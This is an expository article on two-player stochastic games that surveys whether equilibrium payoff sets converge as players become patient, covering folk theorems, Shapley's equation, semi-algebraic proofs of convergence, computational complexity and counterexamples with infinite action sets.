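# Limits of Equilibrium Payoffs in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Very Patient Players

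## The game, its equilibria and what it means for payoffs to converge

A stochastic game is a repeated interaction in which the situation can change. In each period, the game is in one of finitely many situations, called states, and each of the two players chooses an action. The state and the two actions determine what each player earns now and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, gives a standard example in which several firms compete for a market, and what each firm does in one period affects both that period's earnings and the market that all of them will face in the next.

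The discount factor δ is the weight of tomorrow's payoff relative to today's, and players with δ near 1 are patient. Game theorists have long asked which payoffs patient players can reach in equilibrium, and whether the set of those payoffs converges as δ approaches 1. In an ordinary repeated game, which is a stochastic game with a single state, patient players can, by the folk theorem, reach almost any payoff pair that gives each player more than the opponent could hold them to. A similar theorem holds for some games with several states, but in others the set of equilibrium payoffs does not converge.

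### The rules of play

Let K be the finite set of states, and let I and J be the finite sets of actions of player 1 and player 2. For each state and pair of actions, the payoff functions u₁ and u₂ give the players' earnings, and the transition function q gives a probability distribution over the next state. In Renault and Ziliotto's *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games*, both players learn the current state k at the start of each stage, then simultaneously choose actions i and j. Both then see the pair of actions, player 1 earns u₁(k, i, j) and player 2 earns u₂(k, i, j), and the next state is drawn from q(k, i, j).

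Each player sees what the other did, so this is a game of perfect monitoring. But if a player picks an action by tossing a coin, the other player sees the action but not the coin toss, which matters for punishments.

A player who earns u(t) at stage t has the overall payoff

(1 − δ) Σ δ^(t−1) u(t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The factor 1 − δ normalises the sum. The weights 1, δ, δ², … add up to 1/(1 − δ), so without the factor a player who earns 1 at every stage would receive a total of 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99, and payoff sets at different values of δ would not be comparable. With the factor, the payoff is a weighted average of the stage payoffs, so earning 1 at every stage is worth 1 at every δ, and all the payoff sets lie in the same bounded region. As players become more patient and δ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed number of opening stages tends to 0. For example, the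 first ten stages carry 65% of the total weight at δ = 0.9 and less than 10% at δ = 0.99.

Some states are absorbing, meaning once play enters one, it stays there whatever the players do. Bankruptcy or an exhausted mine would be examples.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

A strategy prescribes an action, or a lottery over actions, after every history of states and actions. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Such an equilibrium can depend on empty threats, which are punishments that a player would not actually carry out if the other deviated. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules these out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game after every history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

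A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, not on how play reached it. A stationary equilibrium is a pair of stationary strategies that forms an equilibrium from every starting state.

For a given starting state, write E(δ) for the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs, E′(δ) for the subgame-perfect ones and E″(δ) for the stationary ones. Then

E″(δ) ⊂ E′(δ) ⊂ E(δ).

The right-hand inclusion is immediate. The other holds because, after any history, a stationary pair starts afresh from the current state, where it is an equilibrium by assumption. A player also cannot gain from a history-dependent deviation, because against a stationary opponent the player faces a one-person decision problem, in which some stationary rule does as well as any other rule.

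None of the three sets is empty, since a stationary equilibrium always exists. Fink proved this for finitely many states and actions. When the opponents' stationary strategies are fixed, the best a player can get from each state is today's payoff plus δ times the expected value of tomorrow's state, with today's action chosen to maximize this sum. If two guesses at these values differ by at most c, applying this equation to them gives results that differ by at most δc, so the equation has exactly one solution. Fink then applied Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the resulting best replies and obtained strategies that are best replies to each other. *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964), published the same year, allowed infinite (compact) sets of actions. In Takahashi's model, players do not discount, and the game has at least some fixed chance of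 stopping at every stage. This is closely related to discounting, because a game that stops with probability 1 − δ after each stage reaches stage t with probability δ^(t−1), which is the weight discounting gives to that stage's payoff.

### What players can reach and what they can defend

Every equilibrium payoff must be feasible, meaning that some pair of strategies produces it. It must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the opponent can hold a player to when that player replies as well as possible. A player getting less would do better by switching to a best reply.

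In a stochastic game, the minmax payoff and the feasible set can both vary with the starting state and with δ. In a one-state game, the minmax payoff is that of the one-shot game, and for patient players the feasible set is the convex hull of the one-shot payoff pairs, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

### When a family of sets converges

To say that E(δ) has a limit one needs a distance between sets, and the usual choice is the Hausdorff distance. For closed and bounded sets A and B it is

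d(A, B) = max { max over a in A of d(a, B), max over b in B of d(b, A) },

where d(a, B) is the distance from the point a to the nearest point of B. A Hausdorff distance of at most ε means that every point of A has a point of B within ε, and the other way round. Both halves are needed. The set {0} lies inside the interval [0, 1], so looking from {0} the distance is zero; but the point 1 is a full unit away from {0}, and the Hausdorff distance is therefore 1.

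The intervals [0, δ] converge to [0, 1] as δ goes to 1, because their distance from [0, 1] is 1 − δ. A family that equals [0, 1] when δ is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and {0} at every other δ, has no limit, because it keeps switching between two sets that are a distance of 1 apart as δ goes to 1. It does have a converging selection, which is a choice of one point from the set at each δ such that the chosen points converge. Choosing 0 at every δ gives one.

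It may not even be possible to choose one equilibrium payoff for each discount factor δ so that the choices converge as δ tends to 1. In *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, Renault and Ziliotto (2018) construct a game in which the players cannot see the states. Its equilibrium payoffs fill the square [0.25, 0.35]² for some δ arbitrarily close to 1 and the square [0.65, 0.75]² for others, also arbitrarily close to 1. The nearest corners of the two squares are about 0.42 apart, so no choice of payoffs can converge.

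If a family of sets converges, every point of its limit is the limit of some converging selection. Since the equilibrium payoff sets are bounded, failure to converge means that some payoff is close to an equilibrium payoff at some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, but not at others also arbitrarily close to 1. Convergence allows the players to use different strategies at different values of δ, whereas uniform equilibrium requires a single pair of strategies to work for all δ near 1.

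### The benchmark: one state, observed actions

With a single state, the set of equilibrium payoffs does converge, and the proof of the folk theorem shows why. Results for several states either adapt this argument or run into the points where it fails. The result is called a folk theorem because game theorists already knew it in the 1950s. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, describes the proof as a combination of plans and threats. The players follow an agreed sequence of actions that yields the desired payoff, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player down to the minmax level.

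Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D), with player 1's payoff listed first.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1: D | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who faces D can do no better than 0, so the minmax payoff is 0 for both players. The feasible and individually rational payoffs fill the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3/2). The only stationary equilibrium payoff is (0, 0), at every δ.

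Suppose the plan is (C, C) forever and the threat is (D, D) forever. Following the plan is worth 1. A defector earns 2 once and 0 afterwards, which is worth 2(1 − δ), so the plan is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When δ is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period. Many others appear at δ = 1/2.

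Less equal payoffs require more patience. The players can get close to (1.25, 0.5) by repeating a cycle of three stages of (C, C) and one stage of (D, C), in which player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 is most tempted to defect in the last (C, C) stage before (D, C). Conforming there is worth (1 − δ + δ² + δ³)/(1 + δ + δ² + δ³), and defecting is again worth 2(1 − δ), so conforming is better once δ exceeds roughly 0.77. At δ = 0.9 the cycle yields about (1.21, 0.58), because the (C, C) stages come first and are discounted less. The payoffs approach (1.25, 0.5) as δ approaches 1.

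Patient players in a one-state game can achieve a target payoff exactly, rather than approximate it with a cycle of whole stages. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, restate a lemma of Sorin's, which says that if the game has m action pairs and δ > 1 − 1/m, some fixed sequence of actions yields any given feasible payoff exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma that means δ above 3/4. The target is a weighted average of the payoffs of the m pairs, and each pair's weight in that average is its quota. At every stage the players choose the pair whose discounted weight so far is furthest below its quota. Before stage t the shortfalls add up to δ^(t−1), so the largest is at least δ^(t−1)/m. This is more than the weight of the coming stage, (1 − δ)δ^(t−1), so no pair ever exceeds its quota. A second lemma keeps the payoff still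 to come close to the target at every date. Otherwise a player might reach a point where the rest of the plan was worth less than the minmax payoff, and would deviate.

### Making the punishment credible

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy example because (D, D) is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so both players are willing to carry out the threat. Threats are harder to sustain in another game, from Fudenberg and Maskin.

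| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Player 1: D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Here C is better whatever the other player does, and the one-shot equilibrium gives both players the highest payoff in the table, so reverting to it would reward a player for deviating. The minmax payoff is still 0, because a player who faces D can reply with C and get 0. By the folk theorem, patient players can therefore end up with as little as (0.1, 0.1), for instance if a public lottery chooses (C, C) with probability 0.55 and (D, D) with probability 0.45 at each stage. Whenever the lottery picks (D, D), each player is tempted to switch to C and get 0 instead of −1.

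Aumann and Shapley, in *Long-Term Competition* (1994), which had circulated since the 1970s, and Rubinstein independently proved the subgame-perfect version of the theorem for players who do not discount at all. In their constructions, the players hold a deviator to the minmax level just long enough to wipe out the gain. They also punish anyone who fails to punish, anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. In the game above, a player who punishes by choosing D earns −2 per stage while the victim, replying with C, earns 0, so each punishment must be enforced by the threat of a longer one. Without discounting, the lengths can grow without limit. With discounting, making punishments longer eventually adds little, because even an endless punishment causes only a bounded loss. Fudenberg and Maskin show that each further level of punishment requires a higher minimum δ and that these minimums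 approach 1, so no δ below 1 satisfies them all.

Their remedy for two players is to have both punish at once. After any deviation, each player takes the action that minmaxes the other for a set number of stages, and then both return to the plan. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. In this game one stage of (D, D) is enough. The punishment is worth −(1 − δ) + 0.1δ to each player. Deviating from it by playing C gives 0 now and restarts the punishment at the next stage, so it is worth δ times as much as accepting the punishment. Accepting is therefore better when the punishment's value is positive, which requires δ to exceed 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For the same reason, a player does not gain by deviating when the lottery picks (D, D) in normal play. For a general target (v, v) of this kind, the threshold is 1/(1 + v), which rises towards 1 as v falls towards the minmax level.

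The general theorem for two players needs no special assumption about the game. For every feasible payoff that gives both players strictly more than their minmax payoffs, there is a threshold for δ, below 1, above which it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. If at least one such payoff exists, then for any ε > 0 we can choose finitely many of them so that every feasible and individually rational payoff is within ε of one. When δ exceeds the largest of their thresholds, every feasible and individually rational payoff is therefore within ε of E′(δ). E′(δ) contains only feasible and individually rational payoffs, so both E′(δ) and E(δ) converge to the set of all such payoffs. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990) gives conditions under which E′(δ) and E(δ) are identical for all δ above a computable value below 1.

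A further complication is that the harshest punishment is sometimes a lottery over actions, and the punished player cannot check that the punisher really randomised. Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by making the punisher's later payoffs depend on the actions played, so that the punisher is indifferent among the actions in the lottery.

With three or more players the theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, three players always receive identical payoffs, and the minmax payoff is 0. Whatever the three plan to do, at least one of them can secure 1/4 by deviating, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by assuming full dimension, meaning that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, weakened the assumption to require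 only that no two players rank all lotteries over outcomes in the same way. Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, dropped the assumption and replaced the minmax payoff with an effective minmax payoff, which can be higher. This is the lowest payoff to which a player can be held when either that player or anyone with the same interests may make the best reply. None of this changes the two-player result. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, note that Wen's correction leaves the set of individually rational payoffs unchanged in every two-player game.

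### What a changing state adds

All of these arguments assume that after a deviation the players still face the same game. We can add one absorbing state to the prisoner's dilemma above. If player 1 ever defects while player 2 cooperates, play moves to that state and stays there, and player 1 earns x and player 2 earns 0 at every later stage, whatever they do.

A deviation now alters the game that follows. Breaking the plan of mutual cooperation is worth 2(1 − δ) + δx to player 1, against 1 for keeping to it. With x = 0, the threshold for δ is 1/2, as before. With x = 0.6, it rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. With x = 1.2, no discount factor is high enough, because player 1 gains from deviating both immediately and in the long run. Renault and Ziliotto note that actions have such irreversible effects in investment decisions, the extraction of exhaustible resources and games in which each player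 acts only once.

The available punishment also depends on the current state. In the original state, player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 0 by defecting at every stage, because play then never leaves that state. After the switch, player 1 receives x forever, and player 2 cannot lower that payoff.

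## Why values and stationary equilibrium payoffs always converge

Suppose player 2 ignores their own payoff and tries only to keep player 1's payoff as low as possible. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Its value is the payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can stop player 1 from exceeding. With two players, this value equals player 1's minmax payoff in the original game, so whether it converges as δ approaches 1 matters for every folk theorem. The value always converges in games with finitely many states and actions. The proof is algebraic and also covers the stationary equilibrium payoffs of games that are not zero-sum.

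### Shapley's equation

In a one-shot zero-sum game, a matrix A lists player 1's payoff for each combination of row (player 1's action) and column (player 2's action). By von Neumann's minmax theorem, the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee by randomizing over rows equals the lowest average payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1 by randomizing over columns. This number is the value of the matrix, val(A). *Limit value in stochastic games* (Renault, 2021) gives the example of a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), which has value 1/5. Player 1 guarantees 1/5 by choosing the first row with probability 2/5.

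Shapley's 1953 paper reduced the infinite game to one such matrix for each state. Suppose the players already know what the game will be worth to player 1 from each state tomorrow. Their choice today is then a one-shot game, and its value must be what the game is worth from today's state:

v(k) = val [ (1 − δ) u₁(k, i, j) + δ Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) v(k′) ],

where i and j run over the rows and columns, and the sum runs over the possible next states k′. There is one equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution, for the same reason as in Fink's later proof: changing every entry of a matrix by at most c changes its value by at most c, and the future counts only with weight δ. This also gives a way to calculate the value: start from any guess, apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and the error shrinks by a factor of δ each time. At δ = 0.99, cutting the error to a tenth takes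 about 230 rounds.

In a zero-sum game, a player who always uses the optimal lottery for the current state's matrix does at least as well as the value, whatever the opponent does. Both players therefore have optimal stationary strategies, and every equilibrium gives player 1 exactly the value. It follows that E(δ), E′(δ) and E″(δ) are the same single point.

### A value with a square root in it

Renault's *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) uses a game with one non-absorbing state. Player 1 chooses the row, and the entries are player 1's payoffs.

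| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, and play continues | 1 forever |
| B | 1 forever | 0 forever |

Player 1 wants the game to end with exactly one player having switched to their second action. If both switch at once, player 1 gets nothing from then on.

Write λ for 1 − δ, so that patient players have λ near 0, and let v be the value. The entry for (T, L) is worth (1 − λ)v, because player 1 earns nothing today and faces the same game tomorrow. If player 1 plays T with probability p, the result is p(1 − λ)v + 1 − p against L and p against R. The best p makes these two equal, and v is then equal to p. Substituting v for p gives

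(1 − λ)v² − 2v + 1 = 0.

The roots are 1/(1 + √λ) and 1/(1 − √λ). The second is greater than 1, and no payoff in this game can exceed 1, so v = 1/(1 + √λ). This is 0.909 at δ = 0.99 and 0.990 at δ = 0.9999. The value converges to 1, but slowly, since 1 − δ has to fall by a factor of about a hundred to shrink the gap by a factor of ten.

The square root comes from a trade-off in how often player 1 should risk B. Suppose player 1 plays B with a small probability ε at each stage. If player 2 keeps playing L, the game takes about 1/ε stages to end, and the delay lowers player 1's payoff by about λ/ε. If player 2 plays R, player 1 loses everything with probability ε. The two losses are equal when ε is about √λ.

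Such roots do not arise when only one player has choices to make. That player then has an optimal pure stationary strategy (one without lotteries). The payoff of each pure stationary strategy solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. Two different ratios of this kind agree at only finitely many values of λ. Blackwell concluded in 1962 that a single strategy is optimal for all λ close enough to 0, and that the value converges. With two players, the optimal lotteries keep changing with λ, as they do in the game above, so the proof requires a different argument.

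### Why the value cannot oscillate

A set is semi-algebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe it, or if it is a finite union of such sets. A disc and the curve (1 − λ)v² − 2v + 1 = 0 are both semi-algebraic. On the line, the semi-algebraic sets are exactly the finite unions of points and intervals, so the set {1, 1/2, 1/3, …} is not semi-algebraic. Neither is the graph of sin(1/x) near 0, which crosses the horizontal axis infinitely often.

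Bewley and Kohlberg proved in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976) that the discounted value always has a limit. In the version of the argument that Renault gives, we collect all lists (λ, x, y, w) in which x and y are optimal stationary strategies at λ and w is the value from each state. Let M(k, i, j) be the matrix entry in Shapley's equation with w in place of v. Apart from the requirement that x and y be probabilities, a list qualifies if, in every state k,

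- Σᵢ xⁱ(k) M(k, i, j) ≥ w(k) for every column j, and
- Σⱼ yʲ(k) M(k, i, j) ≤ w(k) for every row i.

These are finitely many polynomial inequalities, so the set of lists is semi-algebraic. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, keeping only some of the coordinates of the points in a semi-algebraic set gives another semi-algebraic set. We can therefore drop the strategies from the lists, which shows that the graph of the value as a function of λ is semi-algebraic.

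Now suppose that the value from some state had no limit as λ goes to 0. It would then rise above some number c and fall back below it infinitely often. But the set of λ at which the value exceeds c is a semi-algebraic subset of the line, so it consists of finitely many points and intervals. Near 0, the value is therefore either always above c or never above it. This contradicts the assumption, so the value must converge.

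Neyman derives two stronger facts from the same premise in *Real Algebraic Tools in Stochastic Games*. For λ close enough to 0, the value only rises or only falls as λ shrinks, and it equals a convergent series in powers of λ^(1/M) for some whole number M. In the game above, M is 2 and the series begins 1 − √λ + λ − λ√λ. Mertens and Neyman later used this regularity to show that each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all δ close to 1.

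Bewley and Kohlberg themselves used a principle of Tarski's about statements built from polynomial inequalities, including those with phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". If such a statement is true of the real numbers, it is true in every real closed field, meaning every number system with the same basic rules of order and algebra. Series in fractional powers of λ form one such field. For a game of given size, the existence of a value is such a statement, so it also holds when λ is a symbol in that field rather than a particular number, and the value is then a series in fractional powers of λ. Bewley and Kohlberg also showed that the value of the undiscounted game with n stages, measured per stage, has the same limit. But this value need not have a series in fractional powers of n. In one of their examples it behaves like (ln n)/n, which no such series can match.

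A newer formula, which Renault attributes to Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), characterises the value without reference to optimal lotteries. Each pair of pure stationary strategies i and j has a payoff γ(i, j) and turns the game into a Markov chain with a transition matrix Q. Δ(i, j) is the determinant of Id − (1 − λ)Q, where Id is the identity matrix. The value is the only number z for which the matrix with entries Δ(i, j)(γ(i, j) − z) has value 0. In the game above, dividing that matrix by a common factor gives the rows (−λz, 1 − z) and (1 − z, −z). Its value is 0 when λz² = (1 − z)², which again gives z = 1/(1 + √λ).

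Since each player's minmax payoff is the value of a zero-sum game, it too converges from every starting state. The limits can differ between states, and in a game with absorbing states they usually do. Neyman extends the result to any number of players. With three or more, the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to may be higher than the most that player can guarantee, because the others randomise independently. Both payoffs are semi-algebraic functions of λ, so both converge. Milman (2002) showed that games with the same numbers of states and actions share a polynomial rate of convergence.

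### Stationary equilibria with general payoffs

When the players' interests are not opposed, there may be several stationary equilibria, and the question becomes whether the whole set of their payoffs converges. Renault and Ziliotto showed that it does, by writing out the equilibrium conditions in the same way. Let x and y be stationary strategies, and let r₁(k) and r₂(k) be the players' payoffs from state k. Write

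R₁(k, i, j) = (1 − δ) u₁(k, i, j) + δ Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) r₁(k′)

for what player 1 gets if the players choose i and j today and follow x and y from tomorrow on, and define R₂ in the same way. Then x and y form a stationary equilibrium with payoffs r₁ and r₂ exactly when, in every state k:

- the numbers xⁱ(k) are at least 0 and add up to 1, and so are and do the numbers yʲ(k);
- Σᵢ Σⱼ xⁱ(k) yʲ(k) R₁(k, i, j) = r₁(k), and likewise for player 2;
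- Σⱼ yʲ(k) R₁(k, i, j) ≤ r₁(k) for every action i of player 1;
- Σᵢ xⁱ(k) R₂(k, i, j) ≤ r₂(k) for every action j of player 2.

The equations ensure that r₁ and r₂ are the payoffs that x and y produce. The inequalities rule out profitable deviations at a single stage, which is enough to rule out all profitable deviations against a stationary opponent. A game with two states and two actions per player has 24 of these conditions in 13 unknowns, including δ, and the number of conditions does not grow as δ approaches 1.

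The set of all (δ, x, y, r) that meet the conditions is semi-algebraic. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, its projection onto δ and the two payoffs from the starting state is also semi-algebraic, and the slice of this projection at each δ is E″(δ). Each slice is compact and, by Fink's theorem, non-empty. Renault and Ziliotto then apply a general theorem about such families of sets, but there is also a direct argument. The distance from any fixed point in the plane to E″(δ) is a semi-algebraic function of δ, so it cannot oscillate and has a limit as δ approaches 1. All payoffs lie in a bounded region, which we can cover with a fine grid. When δ is close enough to 1, the distances from all the grid points have nearly settled. Any two of the sets E″(δ) are then at nearly the same distance from every point of the region, so they are close in Hausdorff distance. The sets therefore converge to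 a non-empty compact set.

Renault and Ziliotto note that the result follows easily from earlier work, though nobody had stated it, and that the proof carries over to any number of players. Since the sets E″(δ) converge and lie inside E′(δ), every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a converging selection of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs.

Neyman proves that some choice of stationary equilibrium is a semi-algebraic function of δ, so the equilibrium strategies can be chosen to converge along with the payoffs. But playing the limit strategies need not give the limit payoffs. In the zero-sum game above, both players use their first action with probability 1/(1 + √λ), which tends to 1. If they used it with probability 1, play would stay at (T, L) forever and player 1 would get 0, although the equilibrium payoffs converge to 1.

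The limit set need not be convex. In a game with a single state, the stationary equilibrium payoffs are the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the one-shot game at every δ. Suppose the players get (2, 1) if both choose their first action, (1, 2) if both choose their second, and (0, 0) otherwise. The one-shot game has three equilibria, with payoffs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3), so the limit of E″(δ) consists of these three points. By the folk theorem, E(δ) converges to a pentagon whose corners include these three points.

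The limit also has no more dimensions than the sets that converge to it. This follows from a theorem in *Triangulation in o-minimal fields with standard part map* (2009), which covers semi-algebraic families among others. So if a game has finitely many stationary equilibrium payoffs at each δ, it has finitely many in the limit. This can fail for families that are not semi-algebraic. For example, finer and finer grids of points in an interval converge to the whole interval, even though each grid is finite.

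### How hard stationary equilibria are to compute

None of this gives a fast way to find a stationary equilibrium, and for general payoffs there may be no fast way. Computer scientists classify such problems using PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, for reasons similar to those behind fixed-point theorems. The hardest problems in PPAD are called PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is already PPAD-complete, and a one-shot game corresponds to a stochastic game with one state.

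Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, studied games in which only one player has a choice in each state. No state then contains a difficult one-shot game, but finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-complete for two players. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang had already shown that the problem is PPAD-hard even at δ = 1/2, so the difficulty does not come from patience. Hansen and Nie proved that it is in PPAD. They also showed that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the problem is just as hard if each player may still be able to gain up to 0.0005 by deviating.

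Deng and colleagues showed in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that finding approximate stationary equilibria is in PPAD when both players choose at once, and Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford showed this independently. Exact equilibria raise a further problem because they can involve irrational numbers. At δ = 1/2, the value of the zero-sum game above is 1/(1 + √½), or about 0.586. Hansen and Nie show that if the players take turns, two-player games with rational data always have a rational stationary equilibrium, but some three-player games have only an irrational one. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, another problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The exact complexity for zero-sum games with simultaneous moves was still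 open when Hansen and Nie wrote.

### Infinitely many actions

The algebraic proof requires finite action sets, and without them even the value of a zero-sum game can fail to converge. In *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, Vigeral (2013) constructed a game with four states in which each action is a number between 0 and 1/16. Two of the states are absorbing and pay player 1 either 1 or −1 forever. The other two also pay 1 and −1, and both players' actions influence how soon play leaves them. Vigeral first chose the values he wanted the game to have, which were sin(ln λ)/16 + √λ from the non-absorbing state that pays 1 and sin(ln λ)/16 − √λ from the one that pays −1. He then used Shapley's equations to find transition probabilities that produce these values and are continuous functions of the actions. As λ falls towards 0, the sine completes a cycle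 each time λ shrinks by a factor of about 535, so the value keeps swinging between roughly −1/16 and 1/16.

In this game the optimal action at λ is λ itself. As the players become more patient, they pass through infinitely many actions, and certain ratios between the transition probabilities oscillate. With finitely many actions, the transition probabilities are linear in each player's lottery, and Vigeral argues that such oscillation is then impossible. Relabelling the actions can make the transition probabilities as smooth as one likes without changing the values, so a lack of smoothness does not explain the oscillation.

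Renault describes a simpler game, a variant of one by Ziliotto, in which the arithmetic is easier to follow. In one state player 1 earns 0 and chooses a number α. Play moves to a second state with probability α, but with probability α² player 1 is stuck with 0 forever. In the second state player 1 earns 1, and player 2 chooses a number β between 0 and 1/2. Play returns to the first state with probability β, but with probability β² player 1 gets 1 forever. For small λ the values from the two states are almost equal, and Shapley's equations reduce to approximately

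v (α + λ/α) = (1 − v)(β + λ/β).

Each player wants to minimize the bracket containing their own action. The minimum is 2√λ, which a player reaches by choosing √λ, so if both could do this, the value would approach 1/2. But player 1 may choose only from 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. When √λ is one of these numbers, the value is near 1/2. When √λ is 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128, the nearest choices are half or twice √λ, player 1's bracket is 2.5√λ, and the value is near 2/4.5, or 4/9. Both cases occur for λ arbitrarily close to 0.

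The transition probabilities here are polynomials, so convergence fails because of player 1's action set, which is an infinite collection of isolated points and therefore not semi-algebraic. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral, 2013) recovers convergence for many infinite games by requiring the action sets, payoffs and transitions to be definable. This condition generalises "semi-algebraic" but still excludes player 1's action set, because a definable subset of the line must be a finite union of points and intervals. Under this condition, the value converges if, for example, the transitions are polynomial, one player has finitely many actions, or only one player has a choice in each state.

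### Strategies that depend on history

The proof for E″(δ) also requires that a stationary strategy be a finite list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A strategy that uses history needs a lottery for each of infinitely many histories, so no finite system of polynomials in these lotteries describes all the equilibria.

If strategies may depend on the last m stages, for some fixed m, we can count the record of those stages as part of the state. The enlarged game still has finitely many states, so its stationary equilibrium payoffs converge. But the memory that an equilibrium requires may grow without bound as δ approaches 1. Suppose a plan has to switch from one action pair to another after exactly half of the total discounted weight has passed. The switch must come after N stages, where δᴺ = 1/2, which is about 69 stages for δ near 0.99 and about 693 for δ near 0.999. For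 most δ, no whole number N satisfies this equation. The discount factors for which one does are 1/2, √(1/2), the cube root of 1/2 and so on, an infinite sequence of isolated points that approaches 1. This set is not semi-algebraic, and Renault and Ziliotto use it to construct a game in which neither E(δ) nor E′(δ) converges.

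## The folk theorem when the starting state does not matter in the long run

Once strategies may depend on history, the payoff sets can fail to converge. This does not happen if the players' long-run prospects are the same from every state. A deviation can then still change the state, but it cannot permanently change what the players can achieve together or how hard they can punish each other. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that in such games the plans and threats of the one-state theorem still work. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, sets out Dutta's three premises, which concern the limit as δ approaches 1:

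- The set V of feasible payoffs is the same from every starting state.
- Each player's minmax payoff is the same from every starting state.
- V has full dimension, which for two players means that it has an area.

The players can also condition their actions on a public lottery. Let V* be the set of payoffs in V that give both players at least their limit minmax payoffs. For each payoff in the interior of V*, there is a threshold below 1 such that the payoff is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff from every starting state whenever δ is above the threshold. If V* has a nonempty interior, E′(δ) and E(δ) both converge to V*, by the same argument as in the one-state case.

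### A dilemma in good times and bad

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma in every period, and times are either good (state G) or bad (state B). In the table, the first letter of each pair is player 1's action.

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in G | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Payoffs in B | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Chance that G turns to B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
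| Chance that B turns to G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If both players always cooperate, the long-run share g of good periods satisfies 0.1g = 0.5(1 − g), because play must enter and leave G equally often. So g is 5/6, and each player earns 2 · 5/6 + 1 · 1/6 = 11/6 per period in the long run.

The harshest punishment is to defect forever. The victim's best reply is also to defect, since cooperating would lower the victim's payoff by 1 and would not change the odds of the next state. Play then spends half of the periods in G and half in B, so the victim averages 1/2. Nobody can hold a player below this, because a player who always defects earns at least 1 in G and at least 0 in B. The long-run minmax payoff is therefore 1/2 from either starting state.

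How patient must the players be to cooperate under the threat of permanent defection? Let d be the amount by which cooperation is worth more from G than from B. Today's payoff is 1 higher in G, and tomorrow's state is G with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, so d = (1 − δ) + 0.4δd, which gives d = (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.4δ). Cooperation is then worth

2 − 0.1δ/(1 − 0.4δ) from G and 1 + 0.5δ/(1 − 0.4δ) from B.

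After a defection in either state, the next state is equally likely to be G or B, and permanent defection is then worth 1/2 on average. Defecting is therefore worth 3(1 − δ) + δ/2 in G and 2(1 − δ) + δ/2 in B. Cooperation is at least as good in G when δ² − 2.8δ + 1 ≤ 0, which holds for δ above about 0.420, and in B when 0.6δ² − 2.4δ + 1 ≤ 0, which holds for δ above about 0.473. The players must be willing to cooperate in both states, so B sets the threshold. Defecting in G also makes a move to B more likely, whereas defecting in B does not affect when the game returns to G.

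If the state never changed, the threshold would be 1/2 in either state. The changing state makes cooperation easier here because cooperating prolongs good times.

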